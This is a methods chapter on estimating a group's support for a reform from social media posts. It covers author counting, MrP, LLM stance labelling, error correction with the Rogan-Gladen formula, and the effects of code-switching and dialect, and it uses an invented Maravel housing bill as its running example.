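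### Counting people instead of posts

A few people usually write most of the posts on any subject. Diaz and colleagues compare counting every post to a survey that people may answer as many times as they like.

Suppose that a group has 200 members, and 100 of them write 1,000 posts about a reform. Ten of these authors write 800 of the posts, and eight of the ten support the reform. The other 90 authors write the other 200 posts, and 36 of them (40%) support it. Within each set of authors, supporters and opponents post equally often. The 100 members who never post support the reform at a rate of 30%.

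| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | (0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 40%) | 72% |
| Authors | (0.1 × 80%) + (0.9 × 40%) | 44% |
| The whole group | (0.5 × 44%) + (0.5 × 30%) | 37% |

Counting posts makes a minority view look like a large majority view. Counting each author once instead removes 28 of the 35 percentage points of error and requires little more than user names. The other seven points come from people who wrote nothing.

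Counting people is difficult because one post often reveals too little to classify its author. Cerina and Duch collected tweets from 492,539 users who mentioned Trump or Biden during the 2020 campaign. They then kept only the 30,154 users with at least five tweets, including one in the final month, which excluded about 94%. A separate sample of 4,459 users with at least ten tweets gave better results, even though it was smaller. The typical error in the gap between the two main parties was 6 points with ten tweets per person and 10 points with five. A higher minimum improves the labels but shifts the sample further towards people who post a lot.

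### Weighting and poststratification

The remaining authors will differ from the group in age, region and other traits. If the researcher knows the group's true make-up, weighting can correct for some of this. Suppose that 30% of a group is under 35, but 80% of the authors are. Support is 60% among the younger authors and 30% among the older ones, so the raw figure is 54%. Weighting each age band by its true share of the group gives (0.3 × 60%) + (0.7 × 30%) = 39%. This method is called *poststratification*. The researcher sorts people into cells, estimates support in each cell, and averages the estimates, weighting each by the cell's share of the population.

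Adjusting for age alone is rarely enough, but adding sex, region and income soon leaves some cells with one author or none. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* (MrP) handles these sparse cells in four steps.

1. List every cell, such as women aged 25 to 34 on low incomes in the north, with the number of group members in it, *N*. The numbers usually come from a census.
2. Fit a regression to the authors. If *p* is support in a cell, the model sets log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) equal to a general level plus an effect for age, one for sex, one for region and so on. "Multilevel" means that the model treats the effects of all regions as draws from one distribution. A region with two authors therefore gets an estimate near the average, while a region with 500 stays close to its own data.
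3. Use the regression to predict *p* for every cell, including empty ones.
4. Multiply each *p* by its *N*, add up the results, and divide by the size of the whole population.

The answer is reliable only if people who post have much the same views as people in the same cell who do not.

### How PoSSUM performed

PoSSUM applies MrP to users of X. After removing organisations and people outside the United States, Cerina used quotas to bring the sample closer to the population in sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o examined each user's profile, picture and recent tweets and chose the most likely answers to survey questions, including how the person would vote. It was instructed to give an explanation before each choice and to score how speculative the choice was. The model labelled real people's posts rather than playing imaginary voters, although Cerina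 calls the result a silicon sample.

The last poll, in October 2024, used about 1,050 users. It predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 state-level contests, missing only Nevada, but this is easier than it sounds because most states are safe for one party. The typical error in the gap between the parties was 7.3 points across all states and about 3 points in the seven swing states. The poll's 90% ranges contained only 61% of the results. Still, its state-level errors were smaller than YouGov's, but larger than those of some pollsters, such as AtlasIntel.

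The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have learned the outcome. That makes the 2024 test stronger than Cerina and Duch's study of the 2020 election, which used a model trained on data from after the vote. Cerina and Duch estimate that collecting the tweets for PoSSUM cost only around $200 per poll.

Accuracy within minorities matters more for studying an affected group, and PoSSUM's was uneven. Other polls showed Hispanic voters moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans since 2020, but PoSSUM showed a shift of only 1.1 points. For Black voters, its estimated shift was 8.7 points, against 8.4 in the other polls, a much closer match than YouGov's. Cerina suspects that the model classified right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly on the assumption that minorities do not support Republicans. If so, it inferred identity from opinion, and a study of Hispanic voters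 alone would have left out the people who had changed sides.

Election pollsters also have information that is missing for most reforms. PoSSUM's regression used the 2020 vote, and a previous vote is a strong guide to the next one. In Cerina and Duch's 2020 study, adding the national swing to each state's previous result gave a typical error of 3 points, half that of their best poll from tweets, although no pollster would have known the exact swing in advance. A new bill has no previous result, and there may be no census of the affected group either. For example, a government is unlikely to know how many live-in domestic workers lack work permits.

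### People who are absent altogether

Weighting by age or region does not help if a person's opinion of the reform affects whether they post. Cerina and Duch call this *online selection*. Suppose 40% of a group supports a reform and supporters are twice as likely to post as everyone else. Then 57% of the people who post will be supporters. If the same is true in every age band and region, weighting by age or region will leave the 57% unchanged.

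Cerina and Duch correct for online selection by adjusting the regression by log(*r*), where *r* is the chance that a supporter enters the sample divided by the chance that anyone else does. In the example *r* is 2, and the adjustment brings 57% back to 40%. In their simulations it cut the bias from about 9 points to under 2. But calculating *r* requires knowing how many supporters there are in the population. Cerina and Duch could take that figure from national polls because they wanted estimates for individual states. A researcher who wants to estimate the group's overall support would already need to know it to calculate *r*.

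Even this correction needs text from some authors on each side of the issue. Cerina and Duch call selection "fatal" when people never discuss a subject on social media because it is taboo or they censor themselves. Many moral reforms concern such subjects, including abuse and illegal work. Archives have a similar gap, since they hold only writing that someone else kept.

Weighting cannot recover the views of people who never posted, because it only changes how much each poster's answer counts. In the example of the 100 authors, 80% of the frequent posters and 40% of the rest backed the reform, so any weighted average of the two lies between 40% and 80%, but true support was 37%. MrP would estimate support among the silent members, but it would base that estimate on the people who post.

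If the researcher knows that half the group posts and that 44% of those who post support the reform, overall support must lie between 22% (if none of the silent half supports it) and 72% (if all of them do). If a survey of the silent half put their support between 25% and 35%, the range for overall support would shrink to between 34.5% and 39.5%.

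## Labelling stance and turning the labels into a percentage

After collecting text from members of the group, a researcher has to decide what each member thinks of the reform. A language model can label thousands of authors in an afternoon, but its mistakes rarely cancel out. If it labels 62% of authors as supporters, true support among them could be 65% or 44%, depending on how often it mislabels non-supporters as supporters. Researchers can measure these errors by having people label some of the same text.

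### Writing the codebook

Labelling starts from the target sentence in the specification, because a topic such as "live-in work" does not specify what a person would be for or against. A writer's stance can be unclear even when the target is precise. *A survey of social media stance detection using non-textual features* (Cavalheiro and Paraboni, 2026) gives an example of a favourable stance on legalising abortion in which the writer says that a woman's body belongs to her and that she should decide whether to have a child, but never mentions the law. Most readers would infer support for legalisation, but it is much less clear whether the writer would support a bill with a twelve-week limit.

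A *codebook* is a set of written rules for choosing labels, including in borderline cases. General definitions are not enough. For *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to misinformation, two people labelled 900 comments, and the researchers had to describe each category in concrete terms for each topic because the abstract definitions gave too little guidance. For the invented Maravel bill, with its housing allowance of 300 crowns, a codebook might include these cases:

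| Post | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Madam woke me at two to iron a shirt. I can't live like this." | Unclear | A complaint about conditions is not a position on the bill. |
| "They close our rooms and I sleep where, for 300 crowns?" | Oppose | A rhetorical question counts if it has only one plausible reading. |
| "Yes, end it. But 300 won't rent a cupboard." | Unclear | The author wants live-in work to end but may not want this bill. Record the condition. |
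| "Why this now? Give us a day off first." | Unclear | Wanting something else first is not opposition. Record the priority. |

*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to label Arabic tweets, including 352 about women driving. One user asks who decided that cars were people's main concern, and says that they need a metro or buses. The labellers marked this tweet as opposed to women driving. Without its hashtag, which means "you will not drive", it would be a statement about priorities. A codebook should specify whether a hashtag is enough to decide the label, because people also use hashtags to join a conversation or to mock it.

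### Building a test set

People then label a random sample of the collected text, working separately and without seeing the model's answers. The researcher uses part of this sample to improve the prompt and keeps the rest as a *test set* for measuring errors. Using the same examples for both would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Agreement between labellers is the first check on the codebook, but the raw percentage can mislead. If most posts take no position on a reform, two careless labellers who mark nearly everything "unclear" will agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026), two people agreed on 84.6% of label decisions, but their average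 kappa was only 0.324. They settled their disagreements by discussion, which produces a single answer for each post but doesn't make the hard posts any clearer.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether labelling errors come from the instructions or the model. After one team has settled the correct labels, two other people label the same texts using only the instructions the model received. If they make the same mistakes as the model, the task is probably ambiguous and the codebook needs revising. If they do well, a different model may help.

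The test set must also contain the kinds of text the model will classify in the study, including posts by members who take no side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit comments on the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza, checked its method on tweets for and against Donald Trump. None of those tweets were labelled neutral, so the researchers used Reddit comments about Israel and Palestine as the neutral examples. A model can pick these out by their subject alone, so the test can't show whether the method recognises a neutral tweet about Trump, as the paper acknowledges.

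### Choosing the categories

With only two categories, "for" and "against", the model has to assign a side to people who have not taken one. Two categories are therefore acceptable only if an earlier step has removed every text without a stance. Three categories are more common. In StanceEval, the third was "None", which covered both tweets with no clear stance and tweets unrelated to the target.

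For most studies it is better to label only the direction of a stance, not its strength. Five categories, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", would match the answer options in many surveys, but short posts seldom reveal how strongly someone holds a view. Labellers may instead judge strength by capital letters and exclamation marks, which again confuses stance with emotional tone. A worker who has thought about a bill for months may write about it calmly but hold a firmer view than someone who writes angrily. When comparing direction-only labels with survey results, it is better to combine the survey's two "support" answers.

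People who say they are neutral should be labelled separately from those whose posts are unclear. Conditional support should also be noted separately. Albalawi and colleagues often found it in the tweets about women driving, where some people accepted the reform only under strict social conditions.

### An example prompt

The prompt should give the model the same target and rules that the human labellers used. For the Maravel bill it could read:

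> Below are all the posts that one person wrote about live-in domestic work between 1 March and 31 May 2027. Decide what position the person takes on this proposal:
>
> "From January 2028, employers in Maravel should have to stop housing domestic workers in their own homes and pay them a housing allowance of 300 crowns a month instead."
>
> SUPPORT: the person wants this proposal to become law.
> OPPOSE: the person does not want it to become law, even if they dislike live-in work.
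> NEUTRAL: the person discusses the proposal and says they take neither side.
> UNCLEAR: the posts do not show a position. Use this for complaints about hours, pay or employers, and for news shared without comment.
>
> Judge the person's position, not their mood. Allow for irony. If they changed their mind, use their latest position. First copy the words that best show the position, then give one label.
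>
> Posts: [the person's posts, oldest first]

This is a *zero-shot* prompt, meaning it contains no labelled examples. Adding a few from the codebook would make it a *few-shot* prompt. Asking the model for the words that decided its label makes errors easier to find, because a human reader can see when the label is based on something irrelevant, such as a complaint about ironing.

### Labelling posts or authors

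Endorsement is a share of people, so each author needs one final label. The prompt above does this by showing the model everything an author wrote about the subject. Labelling each post separately is easier to check, but it needs a rule for combining the labels. A majority vote would mark a worker as "unclear" if she posted nine complaints about her hours and one plain statement that she supports the bill.

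Counting anyone with at least one supportive post avoids that problem but lets errors accumulate across an author's posts. Suppose the model wrongly labels 10% of non-supportive posts as supportive, and that its errors are independent. An author with ten posts, none of them supportive, then has a 65% chance of being counted as a supporter (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Whatever rule the researcher chooses, the test set needs to include final labels for authors, because a low error rate per post can still produce a high error rate per author.

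Some programs also use data on whom an author follows or replies to. Cavalheiro and Paraboni reviewed 51 studies of this kind, most of which rely on people's tendency to associate with others who share their views. Such data can help when an author has written very little, but using them to study an affected group is risky. For example, a domestic worker may follow a union's account for news about permits and reply mainly to relatives. Inferring her stance from the union's would assume the agreement that the researcher is trying to measure.

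### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose people have labelled a test set of 200 authors, of whom 100 support a reform, and the model labels the same authors.

| | Model: supports | Model: does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supports** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **People: does not support** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Four measures summarise the result:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
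|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the model's "supporters" who are supporters | 90/120 | 75% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of real supporters whom the model finds | 90/100 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of everyone else whom the model calls supporters | 30/100 | 30% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / 1.65 | 82% |

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so researchers often use it to rank models. But it does not show whether errors raise or lower the final percentage. The model in the table labels 60% of authors as supporters when the true share is 50%. A model with 90% precision and 75% recall would have the same F1 but label only 42% as supporters.

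The labelled share equals the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision. In a different paper titled *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), about politicians' social media posts, the best model for finding controversial posts had a precision of 86% and a recall of 65%, so it would count about a quarter fewer controversial posts than the test set contained.

### How well current models label stance

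The best systems now score highly on stance labelling. In the StanceEval competition, the winning entry for tweets about women driving had several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and versions of Anthropic's Claude, vote on each label. It averaged an F1 of 90% across the "Favor" and "Against" labels. For tweets about electric cars and a new school calendar, the best entry reached 94%. The organisers' best baseline on women driving, an older model (Qwen 2.5) with a short zero-shot prompt, scored 74%.

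These averages leave out the "None" label. The winner's F1 for "None" on women driving is only about 20%, calculated from the three-label average that Albalawi and colleagues also report. The most common error across the competition was assigning a side to tweets that took no side, such as headlines and factual reports. With this error, a study of endorsement would count members who merely shared the news as supporters or opponents.

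The competition scores may also be somewhat inflated. The winning team on the topic of women driving used published scores to work out what kinds of errors its system was making, then adjusted for them. Another team adjusted its labels to match the published number of tweets in each category. A researcher estimating endorsement can't do this, because those numbers are what the researcher is trying to find.

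Scores on other benchmarks vary with the subject. *MSME* (2025) reports an F1 of 86% for its method on tweets about politicians, 78% on the English tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected in 2016, and 74% on Chinese posts about recent events. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) found that labels from three models matched the account's known political side for 93% of 684 videos, with almost no difference between English and Arabic. But this test covered only videos with a clear stance, posted by accounts whose side the researchers already knew, and the stance of ordinary group members is often harder to determine.

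Stance is hardest to label in indirect texts. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, scored tweets by how much a reader has to infer, for example because the author is sarcastic or never names the target. GPT-4o-mini labelled 86% of a large set of fairly direct tweets correctly, but only 38% of the most indirect ones. It gave too many "against" labels to direct tweets and too many "none" labels to indirect ones. They tried 15 remedies on the indirect tweets, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, looking up background facts and having copies of the model debate, but these often replaced missed stances with invented ones. Newer models should do better than the old ones they tested, but will still tend to make more errors on a group whose members have reason to write indirectly than on a benchmark.

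Before chatbots, the usual method was to train a smaller model on labelled examples. In StanceEval, this method mostly performed worse than prompted language models. It can still outperform them on a narrow task, as it did against zero-shot models in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*.

### How the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion

Two researchers could label the same posts with different models, both reasonable choices, and reach opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, two of them on stance, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another. For the Maravel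 bill, such a hypothesis might be that younger workers support it more than older ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. GPT-4o, the best of them, produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of comparisons and reversed its direction in another 4%. Some tasks led to wrong conclusions more than half the time even with an F1 above 93%.

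Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Some false positives are expected when someone tries 90 or more combinations, but even the seven best models still produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses.

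Prompt wording by itself explained less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain, far less than the task did. Wording still matters because it also affects accuracy, which they counted separately. Close agreement between human labellers did not predict that a model's labels would lead to the right conclusion.

The study is a limited guide to measuring endorsement because it tested differences between sets of texts rather than overall percentages, treated the human labels as correct, and used models that are no longer the best available. It still gives good reason to choose the model and prompt by their accuracy on labelled examples, before seeing any result for the group. The researcher can then run several other reasonable combinations and publish all the results, so that readers know if support for the Maravel bill ranges from 41% to 58% across them.

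### Correcting the labelled share

The labelling errors found on the test set can be used to correct the final percentage. Medical screening has the same problem, because a test can miss a disease or detect one that is not there. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who are ill, and gave a correction.

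Let *S* be the true share of supporters, *L* the share that the model labels as supporters, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The model's "supporters" are the real supporters it finds plus the other people it mislabels:

*L* = *tS* + *f*(1 − *S*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *L* − *f* = *S*(*t* − *f*), and therefore:

***S* = (*L* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)**

Suppose that the model labels 62% of authors as supporters and finds 90% of the real ones. The answer depends heavily on the false positive rate:

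| False positive rate | Calculation | True support |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (62 − 10) / (90 − 10) | 65% |
| 30% | (62 − 30) / (90 − 30) | 53% |
| 40% | (62 − 40) / (90 − 40) | 44% |

The same labels can come from a group in which nearly two thirds support a reform or from one in which most people do not. Collecting more posts would not help, because the same proportion would be mislabelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whether the uncorrected figure is too high or too low depends on the true share. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, the figure is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. The error is largest for unpopular reforms. For example, if 20% of a group supported a reform, the uncorrected figure would be 42%.

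The correction can be large. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied it to a model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the estimated share of promotional posts fell from 23.9% to 15.0%.

With three or more labels, a full table of errors is safer than a single false positive rate. The table shows how often the model replaces each true label with each of the others. For example, a model may mislabel 5% of opponents as supporters, but 40% of people who took no side. Its overall false positive rate then depends on the ratio of these two groups, which varies from one set of authors to the next.

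### How large the test set must be

The correction adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates too. If the model labels *n* authors, and the test set has *m*₁ supporters and *m*₀ others, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[*L*(1 − *L*)/*n* + *S*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *S*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*t* − *f*)²

The middle row of the table above uses 1,000 labelled authors and a test set of 100 supporters and 100 others. The corrected estimate is 53%, but its 95% range runs from about 43% to 63%, so the researcher cannot say whether a majority supports the reform. The uncorrected estimate would have had a range of only three points either way, but that range would have been centred on the wrong number.

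In a medical example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), rapid HIV tests were positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, and the Rogan-Gladen correction reduced this to 2.4%. But the false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate.

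The model may not be needed at all. Labelling 200 randomly chosen authors by hand, without the model, would give a margin of error of about seven points, compared with ten in the example above. With a false positive rate of 10%, the two methods would be about equally precise, and using the model would give a smaller margin if it labelled many more authors. Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a dataset in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of the seven models they tested. On an easier dataset, a corrected model did better. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that 100 human labels alone led to false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined them with uncorrected model labels.

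### Why error rates must come from the group's own writing

Borrowing error rates from a benchmark or an earlier study of the general public saves the time needed to label a test set. The correction still works if the group's level of support differs from that in the old test set, but not if the model makes mistakes at a different rate on the group's writing. For example, if a model has a false positive rate of 10% on the general public's posts and 40% on the group's, using the 10% figure can produce an estimate of 65% support when the true level is 44%.

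Comparisons between groups are even less reliable, because the model's error rates can differ between them. Suppose that 58% of the public and 53% of live-in workers support a bill. The model correctly labels 90% of supporters in both groups, but it also labels as supporters 10% of non-supporters among the public and 30% among the workers. It will therefore label 56% of the public and 62% of the workers as supporters. Correcting both figures with the public's error rates gives 58% and 65%, so the workers appear seven points more supportive than the public when they are actually five points less supportive.

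*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this with real data. Fiedler used language models to mark the answers that two other models gave to biology questions. Both markers were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one of the two models. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends checking *t* − *f*, known as *Youden's J*, before trusting any correction, because the formula magnifies errors when *J* is small. At 0.5, an error of one point in the labelled share becomes two points in the result, and at zero the labels contain no information about support.

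Evidence is mixed on how much error rates differ between groups of people. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual human labellers. On one dataset, the model's labels differed from those of Black labellers 38% of the time and from those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. Two other datasets showed no such difference. Researchers can't know in advance whether error rates will differ between groups in their own data, so they have to measure it.

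If the model misreads a group's older members more often than its younger ones, Edwards and colleagues' advice also implies correcting each age band with its own error rates before weighting the bands to match the population. This requires enough test examples in every band. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found 48 examples per condition too few for a precise result, and warns that a larger test set does not help if its error rates don't apply to the texts in the study.

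Labelling errors can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare view. If 5% of a group opposes a reform, and the model finds 90% of opponents but mislabels 10% of everyone else as opponents, it will report 14% opposition, and about two thirds of the people it counts will be errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, and notes that correcting the percentage with error rates from a test set chosen for convenience can also give a wrong result.

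The corrected percentage also depends on who labels the test set, because the correction treats their labels as correct. In *AraCrypto-ML*, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% using one labeller's judgements and 24.0% using the other's. For an affected group, at least some of the labellers should be members, who are more likely to know when "God bless our generous employers" is a joke. If members and outsiders disagree, the researcher can calculate the percentage separately with each group's labels.

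When a borrowed error rate is wrong, the result is sometimes impossible. If the model labels 25% of authors as supporters and its assumed false positive rate is 30%, the formula gives support of −8%. More often the result looks plausible, and the researcher can't detect the mistake from it. A researcher who has no test set from the group can still try every plausible false positive rate and report the range of results. In the example with 62% labelled as supporters, false positive rates between 10% and 40% give estimates of true support between 44% and 65%, so the researcher can't tell whether most of the authors want the reform.

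## Dialect and switching between languages

Many people write in more than one language, often within a single sentence. Linguists call this *code-switching*, or code-mixing. Suppose that some of Maravel's live-in workers speak Hindi among themselves and English with their employers. One of them posts this about the bill, with the meaning of each word underneath:

| Please | yeh | law | pass | karo, | hum | bhi | insaan | he |
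|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | this | law | pass | do | we | also | human | are |

She means "Please pass this law, we're human too." Anyone who reads both languages would label the post as support, but software built for English may discard or misread it. The workers who write this way may also view the bill differently from those who write in English.

### Where the post can get lost

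Researchers often start by keeping only posts in one language. The software for this usually assigns each post a single language, which works poorly for posts that contain two. *Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (KhudaBukhsh, Palakodety and Carbonell, 2020) uses 2.04 million YouTube comments about the 2019 conflict between India and Pakistan. About 921,000 were in English and 1,034,000 in Hindi typed in Roman letters, so an English filter would have removed more than half of the comments.

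A Hindi filter can also miss the worker's post if it looks only for Devanagari, the script of printed Hindi. Rudra, Rijhwani and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Language Preference for Expression of Opinion and Sentiment*, found that Devanagari tweets came mostly from celebrities and official sources, such as news channels and political parties, while Hindi tweets in Roman letters came from general users. Such a filter would therefore keep posts from many institutions and lose many of the people a researcher wants to hear from.

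Keyword searches can miss Hindi words written in Roman letters because their spelling isn't standardized. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found the word for peace written as "aman", "amaan" and "amun". A search for the Maravel bill with one Hindi word for "law" added would still miss the worker's post, because she used the English word.

Translation can go wrong on words that exist in both languages. For example, "he" is a common spelling of the Hindi word for "is" or "are", but a program may take it for the English pronoun and translate the sentence as if it were about a man. Deleting the Hindi and labelling what remains is worse. If a worker writes "Great speech minister, par hamara kya hoga" ("but what will become of us"), deleting the Hindi leaves only the compliment.

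The classifier may still fail on a post that gets through all of this. If the model labels mixed-language posts "unclear" because it cannot interpret them, and the researcher then drops the unclear posts, those posts are excluded just as they would be by a language filter.

### Language choice and opinion

Losing these posts would do little harm if people expressed the same views in every language. Rudra and colleagues tested this on 430,000 tweets by about 125,000 users, collected between December 2014 and February 2015 under Indian hashtags about sport, films, politics and current events. They trained programs to identify each tweet's language, decide whether it expressed an opinion, and classify the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. The results for users who had written in both languages were:

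| Language and script | Share of their tweets | Negative tweets for each positive one |
|---|---|---|
| English | 65% | 0.35 |
| Hindi in Roman letters | 8% | 1.46 |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 12% | 3.00 |

The other 15% of their tweets mixed Hindi and English. In a set of 3,357 tweets with at least five consecutive words in each language, the Hindi parts were negative 2.2 times as often as they were positive, while the ratio for the English parts was 0.34. Tweets that were negative in Hindi and positive in English were ten times as common as the reverse. Over 90% of the swear words in these tweets were in Hindi. But people did not prefer Hindi for expressing opinions in general.

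The programs classified sentiment correctly only 61% to 65% of the time, and each language had its own program, so differences between the programs could explain part of the gap. But Rudra and colleagues report that the sentiment errors were evenly spread, and such errors would usually shrink a gap this large rather than create it. More seriously, they measured sentiment rather than stance, so the study shows that an English-only corpus would miss much of the anger, but not whether it would overstate or understate support for a reform.

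Research on Catalonia is closer to the question because it measured positions on independence from Spain. *Sí o no, ¿què penses?* (Stewart, Pinter and Eisenstein, 2018) studied tweets from 2017, the year of the region's disputed independence referendum. It classified users as supporters of independence if at least 75% of their tweets with a partisan hashtag used a pro-independence one, and as opponents if at most 25% did. On average, supporters wrote 31% of these tweets in Catalan, compared with 6% for opponents.

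The sample had 713 supporters (75%) and 242 opponents. Keeping only Spanish tweets would lower the share of supporters to 68%, and keeping only Catalan tweets would raise it to 94%, if each user is weighted in proportion to their remaining tweets.

Some of the partisan hashtags were in Catalan, which could create part of the link, but the gap was almost as wide across all the users' tweets (28% against 6%). Geography is harder to rule out because Stewart and colleagues could not restrict the sample to Catalonia. An opponent in Seville may write in Spanish only because she knows no Catalan.

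*Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same events, partly addresses this. The researchers analysed 36 million tweets from autumn 2017. They fixed the opinions of 323 influential accounts at fully for or fully against independence, then estimated other users' opinions from the accounts they retweeted. The correlation between support for independence and use of Catalan was 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The pattern was similar among users whose tweets carried a location in Catalonia.

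Users with moderate views, who leaned slightly towards independence, wrote almost entirely in Spanish, while committed supporters used both languages. A Catalan-only corpus would therefore miss most of the moderates as well as the opponents, and make the movement look more united than it was. The correlation between language and stance is probably somewhat inflated, because retweets counted towards both measures. For example, retweeting a pro-independence politician's Catalan post moved a user towards both independence and Catalan.

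An earlier Scottish study, whose method Stewart and colleagues adapted, found that supporters of Scottish independence used Scots words about twice as often as opponents. But people in Scotland used fewer Scots words when tweeting about their referendum than about other things, while people in the Catalan study used more Catalan when tweeting about theirs. The Catalan users also wrote less Catalan in replies to individuals than in tweets with hashtags, which reach a wider audience. A study that collects tweets in only one language may therefore include or miss the same person depending on whom she is addressing.

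In all these disputes, language is part of the subject or a mark of national identity, so the link may be weaker for a reform of housing or wages. Even in a bitter conflict, the link is not always visible. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found messages of peace in 1.8% of a random sample of 1,000 comments in Romanised Hindi, compared with 2.45% in English, a difference small enough to be chance. A researcher can't predict the size or direction of the link for a new reform, and has to read some of the mixed text to find out.

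### What a language filter does to the estimate

Suppose that each author has written one post about a reform. Of these posts, 70% are in the majority language, and 60% of those support the reform. The other 30% mix languages, and 30% of those support it.

| Posts included | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Majority language only | 60% | 60% |
| All posts | (0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 30%) | 51% |

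The filter raises estimated support by nine points, which is the share of posts discarded (30%) multiplied by the difference in support between kept and discarded posts (30 points).

Without reading the mixed posts, a researcher knows only that overall support lies between 42% and 72%. If bilingual readers label 100 randomly chosen mixed posts and find 30% support, the margin of error for those posts is about nine points. Mixed posts make up only 30% of the total, so they add less than three points of uncertainty to the overall figure.

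### Dialect and simple writing

People who write in only one language may still use a dialect that a model handles badly. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested whether models classify stance differently depending on a text's complexity or whether it is in African American English, a variety that many but not all Black Americans speak. They used three existing datasets: tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump; a second set of tweets about Biden and Trump; and posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama. They used a program to estimate the dialect of each tweet in the first dataset, and a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length to score the complexity of texts in the other two.

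Their main measure was *equal opportunity*, the difference between two true positive rates:

EO = P(model says "favour" | author is in favour, group A) − P(model says "favour" | author is in favour, everyone else)

They calculated EO for "against" in the same way. An EO of zero means the model recognises the position equally well in both groups. If it correctly identifies 80% of opponents who write in standard English but only 70% of those who write in a dialect, EO for the dialect is −0.1.

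According to the abstract, models show "significant stereotypes", such as associating African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section reports "very little bias" on dialect. Of the five models, only FLAN-T5 showed a noticeable pattern, though a weak one. It was somewhat more likely to label tweets in African American English as opposing Trump and tweets in standard English as opposing Biden. The average absolute EO for dialect ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. Only 339 of the tweets were in African American English, so a modest bias could easily have gone undetected or appeared by chance.

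Complexity made more difference, but the direction depended on the target and the model:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Marijuana | Most models missed opposition more often in simple texts; EO reached −0.4 for Mistral |
| Barack Obama | Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to read complex texts as favourable; Falcon did the opposite |
| Gay rights | GPT-3.5 and Llama were too ready to read complex texts as opposed |
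| Joe Biden | All five models were less likely to read very complex texts as opposed |
| Abortion | Little difference |

An EO of −0.4 would badly distort a study of people with little schooling, because many of the opponents would not be counted. But only about 180 of the marijuana posts were opposed, and these were spread over four levels of complexity, so the figure is based on very few texts. A low score also doesn't prove that the model is relying on a stereotype, since the position may have been less clear in the simple posts. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and four small open ones, are also old. The study gives a good reason to check for such errors, but its numbers can't be used to predict how a current model would treat a particular group.

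Newer research finds that models still judge people by their dialect, although it does not test stance. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, gave ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, passages in standard German and in dialect. All ten associated the dialect writers with negative traits. Telling a model that someone wrote in dialect increased the bias, so a labelling prompt should probably not mention the author's dialect.

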